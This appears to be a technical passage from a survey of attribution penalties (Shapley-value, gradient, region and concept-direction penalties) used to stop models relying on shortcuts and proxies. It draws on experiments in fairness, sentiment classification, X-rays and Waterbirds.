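Chau and colleagues designed a penalty that can also act on proxies for kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to each training example. In these models a Shapley value is a linear function of the fitted coefficients, so a penalty on its average square is easy to minimize. The trainer can penalize either the marginal Shapley value (which they call "interventional") or the conditional one ("observational").

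For a linear model with weights $w_4$ and $w_5$ in their example, the marginal value of $x_5$ is $w_5x_5$. The conditional value is

$$w_5x_5 + 0.45\,(w_4x_5 - w_5x_4)$$

In half of all orders, $x_5$ comes before $x_4$, so learning $x_5$ also tells us that $x_4$ is about $0.9x_5$. In the other half, part of $x_5$ is already known from $x_4$. In the refitted model, with weights of 13 on $x_4$ and 0 on $x_5$, the marginal value of $x_5$ is zero but its conditional value is $5.85x_5$. The conditional value is zero for every input only if both weights are zero.

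Chau and colleagues tested both penalties on 3,000 simulated samples, treating $x_5$ as a sensitive feature. Penalizing the marginal value moved the attributions of $x_5$ toward zero, but the model could still use the same information through $x_4$. Penalizing the conditional value moved the attributions of both features toward zero. The researchers measured this only with Shapley values, the same kind of score the penalty acts on, but the linear calculation supports the result.

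Preventing the model from using the proxy makes it much less accurate. With both weights at zero, the model leaves 188 of the 202 units of variance unexplained, compared with 19 when the proxy is available. It also loses $x_4$'s own weight of 4.

To show the effect of a moderate penalty, the table gives the weights that minimize the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the average squared conditional value of $x_5$.

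| $\lambda$ | Weight on $x_4$ | Weight on $x_5$ | Rise in average output per unit of $x_5$ | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 13.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 13 |
| 10 | 7.3 | −2.6 | 4.0 | 94 |
| 100 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 168 |

The output's association with $x_5$ falls steadily, but the weight on $x_4$ rises at first. At $\lambda = 10$ the model puts more weight on $x_4$ than the ordinary model does, and partly cancels the resulting association with $x_5$ by giving $x_5$ a negative weight. The model therefore still relies on $x_5$, which a trainer or a law may forbid. Leaving $x_5$ out of the model's inputs prevents this, because the penalty can then only reduce the weight on $x_4$.

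Conditional values also take more computation because the usual approach draws separate samples for every example and every subset of features. Chau and colleagues' method, which works only for kernel models, avoids the sampling, but its conditional version still requires a matrix inversion and ran more slowly than its marginal version.

If the trainer knows every proxy, a less demanding option is to treat $x_4$ and $x_5$ as one feature. The pair's marginal Shapley value is $w_4x_4 + w_5x_5$, which is zero for every input only if both weights are zero. Accuracy falls by the same amount. On a radiograph, a complete list of proxies would cover most of the image.

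A model can rely on a shortcut that isn't one of its explicit inputs. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) discusses systems that grade spoken English and can depend on the length of an answer. A gradient penalty suits a grader that receives the shortcut as an explicit input, but graders built on fine-tuned encoders don't receive it that way.

### Fairness penalties

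In a practice known as redlining, some banks denied loans based on where applicants lived, which served as a proxy for race. Several researchers have used Shapley values to prevent a model from doing the same, but they differ in what they want to remove.

Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, penalize Shapley values from a second model. At each training step, they fit a linear regression that predicts the main model's score from the protected attribute $z$ alone:

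$$\text{score} \approx \alpha + \beta z$$

The Shapley value of $z$ in this regression is $\beta(z - \mathbb{E}[z])$, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of its squares. Since $z$ is 0 or 1, $\beta$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The penalty is therefore equivalent to penalizing the square of that difference, and it captures proxies whether or not the trainer has identified them. The main model doesn't need $z$ when it makes predictions.

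Hickey and colleagues raised the penalty's share of the loss from 0 to 0.9 on three datasets. On simulated data that included proxies, $\beta$ fell from 0.404 to 0.142, while accuracy and AUC each fell by 0.04. On census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the gaps between groups narrowed, and accuracy and AUC fell by about 0.04. On a commercial credit dataset, with age as the protected attribute, the gap in favorable decisions disappeared, but only because every score passed the threshold of 0.85. AUC fell by about 0.07. When the penalty's share was 0.7, a gap of 3.5 percentage points remained, and the model still distinguished between applicants.

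Equal average scores don't guarantee equal outcomes. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) makes the stronger claim that a negligible average absolute Shapley value for the protected attribute is equivalent to demographic parity, meaning that the model's score is independent of the attribute. A counterexample in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) refutes the equivalence, and Mougan Navarro works through the counterexample in full in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025).

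Let $x_1$ be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the protected feature be $x_2 = x_1^2$, so the two groups have values of 1 and 4. The model gives each person the score $f = x_1$. The marginal Shapley value of $x_2$ is zero because the model does not use it. The conditional value is half the average of $x_1$ within the person's group, which is also zero because the two values of $x_1$ in each group sum to zero. But if a bank approves everyone with a score above 1.5, it approves half of the group with $x_2 = 4$ and nobody in the other group.

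A penalty on either Shapley value of $x_2$ would be zero for this model. Hickey and colleagues' penalty would also be zero, because the groups have the same average score. Mougan Navarro proves that in linear models with independent features, a zero Shapley value for the protected feature does imply demographic parity. For other cases, the thesis proposes a stricter test, that the attributions of all features together be independent of the protected attribute. The attributions add up to the output, apart from a constant, so if they pass this test, the output is also independent of the protected attribute. The model above fails because the marginal attributions of $x_1$ are −2 or 2 in one group and −1 or 1 in the other.

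Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, aim instead to remove the influence of the protected attribute while preserving each permitted feature's original influence. In their example, some clerks set interest rates using salary $x_1$ and race $z$, so the rate is a base rate minus $x_1$ minus $z$. Zip code $x_2$ has no effect on the rate but has a correlation of $r$ with race. If a bank trains a model on these rates without race, the model gives zip code a weight of $-r$, so removing the protected attribute results in automated redlining.

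Their remedy is to train with race included and then average it out:

$$\hat y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Z'}\big[f(x, Z')\big]$$

Here $Z'$ is drawn from the whole population, whatever the applicant's other features are. In the loan example, the weight on zip code stays at zero. In the five-feature example, this method gives the model with weights of 4 and 0. Its error is much larger than the refitted model's, 100 instead of 19, but it doesn't use $x_4$ to replace $x_5$. The average output still rises by 3.6 per unit of $x_5$, because $x_4$ had an effect of its own.

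Grabowicz and colleagues also propose a version that works as an attribution penalty. It sets a target for the Shapley value of each permitted feature, equal to its Shapley value in the original model. A trainer who penalizes $x_5$ could likewise penalize any change in the attribution of $x_4$. This works only if the original model separates the effects of the two features correctly. When two features almost always move together, the data contain little information about how to divide the effect between them.

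### Interchangeable features

In the extreme case, two features are equally good predictors and the data give no reason to prefer one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have three desirable properties at once. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as the average size of its Shapley value. A ranking is

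- faithful to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$,
- stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce,
- complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other.

The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one possible model gives more importance to $j$ and another gives more to $k$. A complete ranking must order the two features, so suppose it places $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including the one that gives more importance to $k$. But a faithful ranking must place $k$ above $j$ for that model, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking places $k$ above $j$.

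Suppose that swapping two features leaves their joint distribution with the label unchanged. If a model gives them unequal importance, swapping its two inputs produces a new model that has the same expected loss but ranks the two features in the opposite order. Neural networks, boosted trees and most other common models allow this swap. Correlation between the features matters only as a reason to believe the assumption that swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged.

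Each ranking can be correct for its own model, so the theorem doesn't imply that the attributions are wrong. Caraker and colleagues trained boosted trees repeatedly on simulated data and found that two features with equal effects swapped ranks in about half of all pairs of models. Their results are inconsistent about how much the effects must differ to prevent this. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

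The theorem doesn't cover a penalty on one of two interchangeable features. Caraker and colleagues list a training algorithm with built-in feature preferences as one of the few exceptions, and such a penalty is a built-in preference. It can make every training run rank the penalized feature below the other. But if the two features are exact duplicates, as in the earlier Shapley examples, the model can move all the weight to the unpenalized one without changing any prediction on real data. The stable ranking then reflects the trainer's choice of which feature to penalize, and no one can confirm from the data that the choice was right.

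The theorem also affects how to evaluate a penalty. If the named feature's importance varies between ordinary training runs, it may be high in one unpenalized model and low in one penalized model by chance, so a trainer should compare several runs with the penalty against several without it.

Caraker and colleagues argue that a fairness audit of a single model is a coin flip when a proxy for a protected attribute is correlated with a permitted feature of similar importance. This is true of conclusions about the training procedure, since another run could reverse the ranking. But a regulator usually wants to know about the model a bank uses, and the ranking can still be faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the features can't be separated. The equivalent for an attribution penalty is to treat the correlated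 features as one.

### When using a proxy is a failure

Sometimes the trainer wants the model to use the proxy. Chau and colleagues also tested the marginal penalty when $x_5$ becomes less reliable after training, as might happen if a clinic changes measuring devices. They added noise to $x_5$ in the test data. Without a penalty, the error rose rapidly with the noise. With a stronger penalty, the error on clean data was somewhat higher, but noise raised it much less.

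The linear model gives the same result. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 adds 10² × 1.5² = 225 to the ordinary model's error variance. The refitted model, with a weight of 13 on $x_4$, has an error variance of 19 regardless of the noise, so it does better than the ordinary model whenever the noise has a standard deviation above 0.44. A conditional penalty strong enough to remove both features would leave an error variance of 188, because it discards a measurement that still works.

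The proxy helps here because the relationship between $x_4$ and the label hasn't changed. In the X-ray example, the relationship between hospital and disease changes, so a network that identifies the hospital from the shape of the image border will fail at a new hospital for the same reason as one that reads the token. But if the original hospital only switched to new tokens, the border would remain as useful as before.

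In fairness cases, whether a model may use a related feature can depend on law as well as prediction. Grabowicz and colleagues contrast redlining with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women were admitted less often overall because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. The process was judged legal, so a model of those decisions could use the choice of department even though it is related to gender. A permitted feature can also carry the effects of earlier discrimination. If a loan applicant's salary depends partly on race, Grabowicz and colleagues propose first removing that part, for example by modeling pay from job skills, and then using the corrected salary to set the interest rate.

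To check whether a penalized X-ray network uses a proxy for the token, the trainer can compare the network's average scores at the two hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis. A large gap suggests the network still uses information about the hospital, but the gap could also arise because one hospital's patients are more seriously ill. Swapping tokens can't detect a proxy, since the network may use one without responding to the token.

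## What experiments show about reliance and generalization

None of the five premises holds in general, so a trainer has to test each penalized model. The most direct test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes, as in the hospital-token swaps. The edits must be realistic, which is easy when the feature is a token or a word but hard when it is the angle of an X-ray.

A second test measures accuracy on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A model that still uses the shortcut will make errors there. But accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, and a model that has dropped the shortcut can still do badly if it has learned nothing to replace it.

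A third kind of evidence comes from attribution methods that were not used in training. Checking them takes little compute, but they can share a flaw with the method that was used. For example, Dimanov and colleagues' gradient penalty also lowered gender's rank under SHAP and LIME, although the networks probably still used gender.

The guided attribution alone can't show whether a model relies on a feature, because training lowers it directly. It is informative only when it has hardly changed, because then the penalty has failed to lower even the attribution it targets.

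Experiments on small images show that attribution scores and accuracy can diverge. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* proposes a "wrong reason" score, the share of the forbidden area that an attribution highlights, and warns that a score of zero doesn't establish that the model uses the right features. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) reports this score for several attribution methods on Decoy MNIST and a version with pictures of clothing. Each penalty mainly improved the score of the attribution method it was applied to. Combining penalties on different methods improved the other scores too, but accuracy was about as high with one penalty as with several. So an attribution method that wasn't penalized may still highlight a shortcut that the network has largely stopped using.

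### Guiding one layer of a sentiment classifier

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz made the most thorough comparison of guided and held-out attributions in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024). They trained a transformer on 6,920 sentences from film reviews to tell positive from negative. Each sentence came with a rationale, the words that justify its label according to human annotations. They penalized the average absolute difference between the model's attributions and the rationale.

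They guided three attribution methods in separate experiments. Top-layer attention uses only the attention weights of the last layer. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and gradient times input also depends on the whole network. They used two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, only as checks because both are too slow for training. DecompX splits the vector for each word into contributions from all the input words and carries these contributions through every layer.

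The table gives averages over 15 training runs. The attribution columns measure agreement with the rationales, where 100 means every rationale word ranks above every other word and 50 is chance. The last two columns give F1 scores, the first on new sentences from the same source and the second averaged over four datasets of longer film reviews and reviews of businesses and products.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | F1, same source | F1, new sources |
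|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Attention, forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
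| Rollout, forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Gradient × input, forced low | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

The penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled that method's agreement with the rationales. Among the other methods, only ALTI's agreement rose noticeably, while DecompX's stayed at about 58. Someone who looked only at the guided attribution would have concluded that the classifier had learned to use the right words.

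A model with a two-word input shows how this can happen. Suppose the rationale word carries the number $u$ and the other word carries $v$. In the lower layer, the rationale word's position attends equally to both words, so it holds ½$u$ + ½$v$. The top layer attends only to that position and outputs its value. Top-layer attention is 1 for the rationale word and 0 for the other, so the penalty is zero. But the output, ½$u$ + ½$v$, depends equally on both words.

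Rollout multiplies the attention weights along each path from a word to the output. If we ignore the connections that carry each layer's input forward unchanged, the second word gets 1 × ½ = ½, which is correct here. Lowering that score requires changing the lower layer. Ferreira and colleagues' scores for individual layers fit this explanation: the penalty on attention improved agreement with the rationales only in the top layer.

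The ordinary penalties on rollout and gradient times input hardly changed even the attributions they penalized. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen the penalty's weight by how well the model classified validation sentences, which favors weights too small to move these attributions. They therefore trained more models, shown in the "forced low" rows, to minimize the classification loss while keeping the penalty under a limit close to the lowest value that training could reach.

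Under this limit, guiding rollout raised agreement under every held-out method, and agreement under DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3. This is good evidence that the model changed throughout its layers, but the classifier also became less accurate on both familiar and new sources. The change carried over only partly to new text. On 50 annotated business reviews, agreement under DecompX rose from 60.3 to 67.9.

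Training models to have low gradient-times-input attributions was less reliable. Only about one run in three reduced both losses, so Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra models to get 15 usable runs.

They also tested the attribution methods on the ordinary classifier by keeping or removing the words that each method ranked highest. DecompX and ALTI identified the influential words best, so they are reasonable checks. Removing words from the penalized classifiers' inputs in the same way and comparing the effects would have measured reliance more directly.

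### Accuracy gains with another cause

The ordinary attention penalty improved average F1 on new sources by about one point, although DecompX shows no greater use of the rationale words. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the gain came from fewer bad runs. On the long film reviews, average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 while the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. The penalty seems to have made training less likely to produce models that generalize poorly, without making the better ones rely more on the rationales. Across runs, agreement with the rationales didn't predict F1 on new sources.

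A control experiment with deliberately wrong annotations can expose this kind of gain. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran one in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, using models that answer questions about photographs. Such models often guess from the question alone, for instance by giving the most common answer to questions of that type. These guesses often fail on the test set, VQA-CPv2, because its distribution of answers differs from that of the training set.

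Shrestha and colleagues studied two penalties, HINT and SCR, that push the model's gradients toward the image regions people consider important. Without either penalty, the model answered 40.1% of test questions correctly. The table shows the results of replacing the human annotations.

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The opposite of what people chose | 48.0% | 49.2% |
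| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The content of the annotations made no difference to accuracy. A model reached 48.9% when trained with a penalty that used no image regions and only pushed the scores of all answers toward zero on 1% of the training data.

These models probably relied less on the language shortcut, since their accuracy rose where the shortcut fails. But the gain doesn't show that they used the marked regions instead. With the human annotations, the region with the largest gradient was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

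Shrestha and colleagues also cite the fall in training accuracy, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, as evidence that the models do not use the image properly. But a model that gives up a shortcut that works on the training data may lose training accuracy even if it has learned the right features. The control with random annotations separates these two explanations better and requires only additional training runs.

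### Shortcuts inside the permitted region

Medical images are often difficult because the shortcut has no definite location. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compares an artificial task with two X-ray tasks. In the artificial task, networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two, and the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer. The test images reversed the box's position, so ordinary networks got every comparison wrong, with an AUC of 0. Gradient penalties stopped networks from relying on the box, though training was unstable. Networks whose attributions overlapped more with the crosses generalized better.

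This relationship disappeared on X-rays. For the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, Viviano and colleagues combined images from two hospital datasets. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one dataset, and in testing 90% came from the other. The mask excluded the edges of the image, where earlier heatmaps had highlighted the shoulders. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The permitted regions were boxes doctors had drawn around signs of pneumonia.

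The table compares AUC with the overlap between the permitted region and the most important parts of the image. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. Viviano and colleagues found the important parts by blanking out small squares and measuring the change in output, so no training penalty used this score.

| Training | AUC, heart | Overlap, heart | AUC, pneumonia | Overlap, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
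| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the difference between class scores | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Penalty on internal activations | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The best AUC on the heart task came with the lowest overlap. On the pneumonia task, the penalty on internal activations raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while halving the overlap. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the link between good attributions and good generalization is "tenuous".

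The results suggest that the networks still found the shortcut inside the permitted region. The beam's direction changes how the whole chest appears, so a network can use only the lungs and still rely on the shortcut, which violates the fifth premise. Overlap with the mask can't detect this, because it measures which region the network uses, not what information it takes from that region.

On pneumonia, penalizing the difference between class scores raised the AUC from the ordinary network's 0.20 to 0.49. An AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing, which is what reliance on a reversed shortcut produces, so the rise suggests that the penalized network relied much less on the direction of the beam. Its AUC was still no better than guessing because it had not learned enough about pneumonia to replace the shortcut. Ordinary networks reached 0.76 when the direction was unrelated to the disease.

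The improvements may be larger than a trainer would get in practice, because Viviano and colleagues chose the training settings and stopping point using validation images in which the shortcut was also reversed. A trainer usually has no such images. When the training data contained no shortcut, none of the methods improved AUC by more than 0.01.

### Opposite masks on the same photographs

Waterbirds-100 offers a cleaner test because the shortcut lies mostly outside the object. In its training images, every landbird has a land background and every waterbird has a water background. In testing, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either. Rao penalized networks for attributions outside boxes drawn around the birds, using boxes on only 1% of the training images. The penalty is

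$$-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i M_i A^+_i}{\sum_i A^+_i}$$

where $A^+_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the box. The fraction is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box.

The most prominent result is for B-cos networks, which compute their own exact attributions. Their accuracy on waterbirds with land backgrounds rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. Accuracy on landbirds with water backgrounds was lower and rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%, although Rao calls waterbirds on land the worst group.

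Rao also trained networks to classify the background instead of the bird, with a penalty on attributions inside the boxes. The training labels are the same in both tasks because bird and background always agree in the training images. The two sets of networks differ only in which region the penalty favors, so comparing them isolates the effect of the mask. The next table shows, from Rao's full results, how often networks classified images according to the bird when bird and background disagreed, averaged over the two groups.

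| Network and guided attribution | Penalty favors background | No penalty | Penalty favors bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, its own attributions | 34% | 40% | 48% |
| No bias terms, exact integrated gradients | 34% | 39% | 48% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, gradient × input at the last convolutional layer | 42% | 47% | 58% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, gradient × input at the pixels | 48% | 47% | 45% |

In the first three rows, the networks' reliance moved in the direction the penalty favored. This is strong evidence for attribution penalties. General regularization can't explain it, because its effect wouldn't depend on which region the penalty favors. Rao also chose the training settings with validation images in which bird and background always agreed, so the choice used no information about the test. Results for single groups often varied by several points between runs, but the pattern is consistent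 across three attribution methods.

The effects are moderate, however. Even with a penalty that favored the bird, the networks classified about half of these images by the background.

The penalty failed for pixel-level gradient times input in the ordinary network. The differences in that row are small and in the wrong direction. Hesse and colleagues found that this attribution approximates integrated gradients poorly in ordinary networks. The second row instead uses their networks without bias terms.

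Guiding the last layer worked for photographs but failed for sentiment. A likely reason is that each position in the last layer of a convolutional network still responds mostly to the part of the image around it, whereas a single attention layer in a transformer can move information between any two words. A position in a transformer's top layer is therefore weaker evidence of which words the model used.

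### Attributions closer to the decision

If poor attributions explain some of the failures, better ones should help. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, replaced gradients with a search over regions of the image. They divide each image into 50 regions and look for a small set that supports the prediction, adding at each step the region that helps most. Let $F(S)$ be the score for how well the regions in $S$ support the prediction, $v_1$ the first region chosen and $H$ the region that people marked. The main penalty is

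$$\lambda_1\,F(\{v_1\}) \quad \text{if } v_1 \text{ overlaps too little with } H$$

and zero otherwise. A second term penalizes later regions outside $H$ if adding them raises $F$ by more than a set amount. The model remains free to use other regions as long as its main evidence is in the right place. Training applies the penalties only every few steps, and only to examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently.

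These scores come from the model's outputs on parts of the image, so they are closer to a test of reliance than a gradient is. But the inputs are missing most of the image, which brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs. The table gives accuracy on two sets of photographs.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Region penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 60.8% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
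| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 51.5% | 53.7% | 56.9% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.7% | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 67.1% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 72.5% |

Models trained with the region penalty were at least as accurate as ordinarily trained models in every case, but each pass through the data took up to 11 times as long.

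There is less evidence about reliance. Chen and colleagues report that the most important region fell on the marked object more often after training. For example, the rate rose from 43.6% to 54.6% for ViT on Saliency-Bench. But they measured this with the same attribution method that guided the training. They also did not test the models where a known shortcut fails, or try random masks, which would show whether the accuracy gains depended on the annotations.

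The test with noisy images gave mixed results. Noise lowered CLIP's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points after ordinary training and by 3.9 after training with the penalty, although the penalized network remained slightly more accurate. ResNet-101 lost 10.2 points with the penalty and 13.3 without it.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to a language model that reads screenshots of Android apps and chooses where to click. The share of correct clicks rose from 84.61% to 89.23%. These percentages match 55 and 58 correct clicks out of 65, so if the test set had 65 tasks, the improvement was three clicks.

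*Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) applies the training penalty to the difference between two classes' activation maps, which are heatmaps computed from a network's last layer. Earlier penalties on these maps use only the one for the correct class. With two classes, the predicted probability depends only on the difference between the class scores. Adding the same pattern to both maps raises both scores equally and leaves the prediction unchanged, so one map can be made to show almost anything. Subtracting one map from the other cancels the added pattern.

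They tested this on networks trained to highlight image edges. The difference maps still showed the chest in X-rays and the area around the eyes in faces. They then trained new networks with three penalties that use the correct and wrong classes' maps. The first matches the difference between the two maps to human annotations. The second matches the correct class's map to the annotations and the wrong class's map to their inverse. The third makes the wrong class's map the inverse of the correct class's map. The table gives average AUC over ten runs.

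| Penalty | Chest X-rays | Fake irises | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class only | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference between maps | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Both maps matched to annotations | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Maps made opposite | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

All three were slightly worse on X-rays, and on irises the differences were much smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.09. The clearest gain was on synthetic faces, but only for images from the StyleGAN family of generators, one of which had also supplied fake faces for training. With the difference penalty, AUC rose from 0.713 to 0.804 on StyleGAN2 faces but fell slightly on faces from two other generators, ProGAN and StarGAN. Every network in the comparison had a penalty based on human annotations, so these results don't show whether such annotations are better than none.

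### Annotations and sufficient features

Annotation quality matters most when the penalty constrains attributions inside the mask. Rao enlarged the boxes by up to 50% and found that penalizing the share of attribution outside the box worked almost as well as before, while a penalty that pushes attributions inside the box to be uniform performed clearly worse. When the box is too large, the uniformity penalty encourages the model to use background, whereas the first penalty only stops penalizing the use of some of it.

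Even accurate annotations can reduce accuracy if the marked features aren't enough to predict the label. A bird's appearance determines its class, so a network loses no essential information by ignoring the water. But the sentiment of a review may depend on words outside the rationale, which could explain why classifiers lost accuracy when Ferreira and colleagues forced rollout to match the rationales. Surroundings also help identify objects in ordinary photographs, and Rao generally found a trade-off between accuracy and keeping attributions inside the boxes.

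Pukdee and colleagues describe this trade-off mathematically. Let $\mathcal{H}_c$ be the set of models that satisfy the attribution constraint and $h^*_c$ the best model in that set. If we leave out small corrections for checking the constraint on a finite sample, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error of a model trained on $n$ labeled examples is at most

$$\text{err}(h^*_c) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_c) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

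The second term measures how easily models in the set can fit noise. A constraint makes the set smaller, which reduces this term, so training needs fewer labels. But if the constraint excludes the best models, the first term rises, and more data can't reduce it.

Linear regression illustrates how much a mask can help or hurt. With $d$ features, $n$ examples and noise of variance 1, estimating the weights adds an average squared error of $d/n$ at the training inputs. Suppose there are 100 independent features and a mask correctly excludes 90 of them. With 200 examples, the added error falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the mask wrongly excludes one feature with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 0.5, the error rises by about 0.25. The total of about 0.3 is still lower than the 0.5 without a mask. With 1,000 examples, however, the added error is about 0.26 with the mask and 0.1 without it.

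This fits Liu and Avci's finding that setting attribution targets for insults helped most when they had few labeled comments. Pukdee and colleagues also found the largest benefits with few labels. In one experiment, they gave a linear model the exact gradient of the function it had to learn, which left only the constant term to estimate from the labels.

For networks with one hidden layer, an ordinary penalty didn't keep the gradients close to the correct ones at new inputs. Alternating between two steps worked better. The first step finds a model that nearly satisfies the constraint and agrees with the current model on unlabeled data, and the second trains the current model on the labels and the constrained model's predictions. This method was also the most accurate in most tests on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, where the constraints came from simple rules such as looking for the word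 "delicious".

The theorem doesn't explain the gains on Waterbirds-100 because it assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Rao's ordinary B-cos network was already 99.4% accurate on landbirds on land and 96.5% accurate on waterbirds on water. The penalty helped on combinations that never occur in training.

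## Penalties on concepts inside the network

Some shortcuts, such as the direction of an X-ray beam or the brightness of a scan, can't be masked because they aren't confined to particular pixels. A network may still represent such a property as a concept direction, the direction in which a layer's activations change when the property changes. A trainer can then penalize the output's attribution to that direction. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a penalty. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues tested many versions of it and studied how the activations change in response to the penalty.

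### From pixels to directions

The trainer picks a layer and splits the network there. The encoder, below the split, turns an input into activations $z$, a list of numbers. The readout $s$, above the split, turns the activations into an output, such as the score for "waterbird".

Fel and colleagues estimate the direction from examples with and without the concept. For the background of bird photographs, they placed 64 birds on both a land and a water background and ran the 128 images through the encoder. The direction is the average difference between the two versions, scaled to length 1:

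$$v = \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{water}} - z_{\text{land}}\big]$$

Both images in a pair show the same bird, so the difference mostly reflects the background. Nobody has to label the birds.

In the simplest version, the attribution is the output's gradient along this direction, and the penalty is its average square:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(z) \cdot v)^2\big]$$

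For example, if the activations for water and land differ by (3, 4) on average, the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the output's gradient with respect to the activations is (2, 1), the attribution is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the penalty is $4\lambda$.

Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by $z \cdot v$, the amount of the concept in the activations. Two other versions don't use a gradient as the attribution. The noise version adds a random amount of the concept direction and measures how far the output moves. The shuffle version replaces the amount of the concept with the amount from another example and again measures how far the output moves. This is close to measuring reliance directly, but for a concept direction instead of an input feature.

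A network can represent a concept without using it. For example, a résumé screener's activations may reveal an applicant's gender even if the applicant's score stays the same when only the gender is changed. To test whether a network represents a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. An attribution penalty is meant to stop the network from using the concept, but it can leave the representation intact, which lets people still monitor the concept.

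### Birds that always match their background

Fel and colleagues built their own set of Waterbirds images. Its 2,066 training birds all match their backgrounds, as in Waterbirds-100. The test set contains 256 other birds, half waterbirds and half landbirds, and shows each on both backgrounds. They used DINOv2, a network that had already learned general image features without labels. In the hardest setting, they trained all of its parameters and re-estimated the background direction every 100 steps.

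Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy averaged 51.6% over three runs. With a penalty at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution. Because each test bird appears on both backgrounds, these figures also limit how much the network can rely on the background. If the network is right for at least 97.7% of birds on each background, swapping the background changes the predicted class for at most 2 × 2.3% = 4.6% of birds. At 93% accuracy, the limit is 14%.

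This is a far larger effect than Rao found with boxes drawn around birds, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. DINOv2 is a stronger starting point, and the 64 pairs show how the activations change when only the background changes, information the training set lacks.

The penalties were somewhat less effective at the ninth block, an intermediate layer, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% with gradient times input to 93.8% with shuffling. When the encoder was frozen, all seven attributions tested gave more than 94%.

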